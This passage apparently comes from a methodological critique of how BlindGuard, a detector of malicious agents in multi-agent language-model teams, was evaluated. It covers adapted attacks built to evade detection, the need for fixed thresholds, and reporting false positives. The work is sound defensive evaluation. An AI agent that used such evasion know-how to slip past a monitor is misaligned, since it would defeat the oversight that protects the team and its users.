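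An adapted attack must also remain harmful, since a message can escape any detector by being harmless. Experimenters therefore need to run each adapted attack without a defence as well. Zhang and colleagues did this and found how much damage their attackers gave up for stealth. The results for BlindGuard's imitators lack this comparison.

Finally, the detector should use the same threshold for every attack, set on harmless traffic, and the test should report the false-positive rate at that threshold. The team's accuracy on harmless questions is not a substitute, because it can stay high even when the detector flags many harmless agents. In attack-free tests on CSQA, the team's accuracy was 90.0% without BlindGuard and between 88.3% and 90.0% with it. If BlindGuard had flagged its usual three agents out of eight, its false-positive rate would have been 37.5%. On a quiz, the remaining agents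 could still correct mistakes by majority vote, but a team in which each agent has a different job could not replace the missing work.
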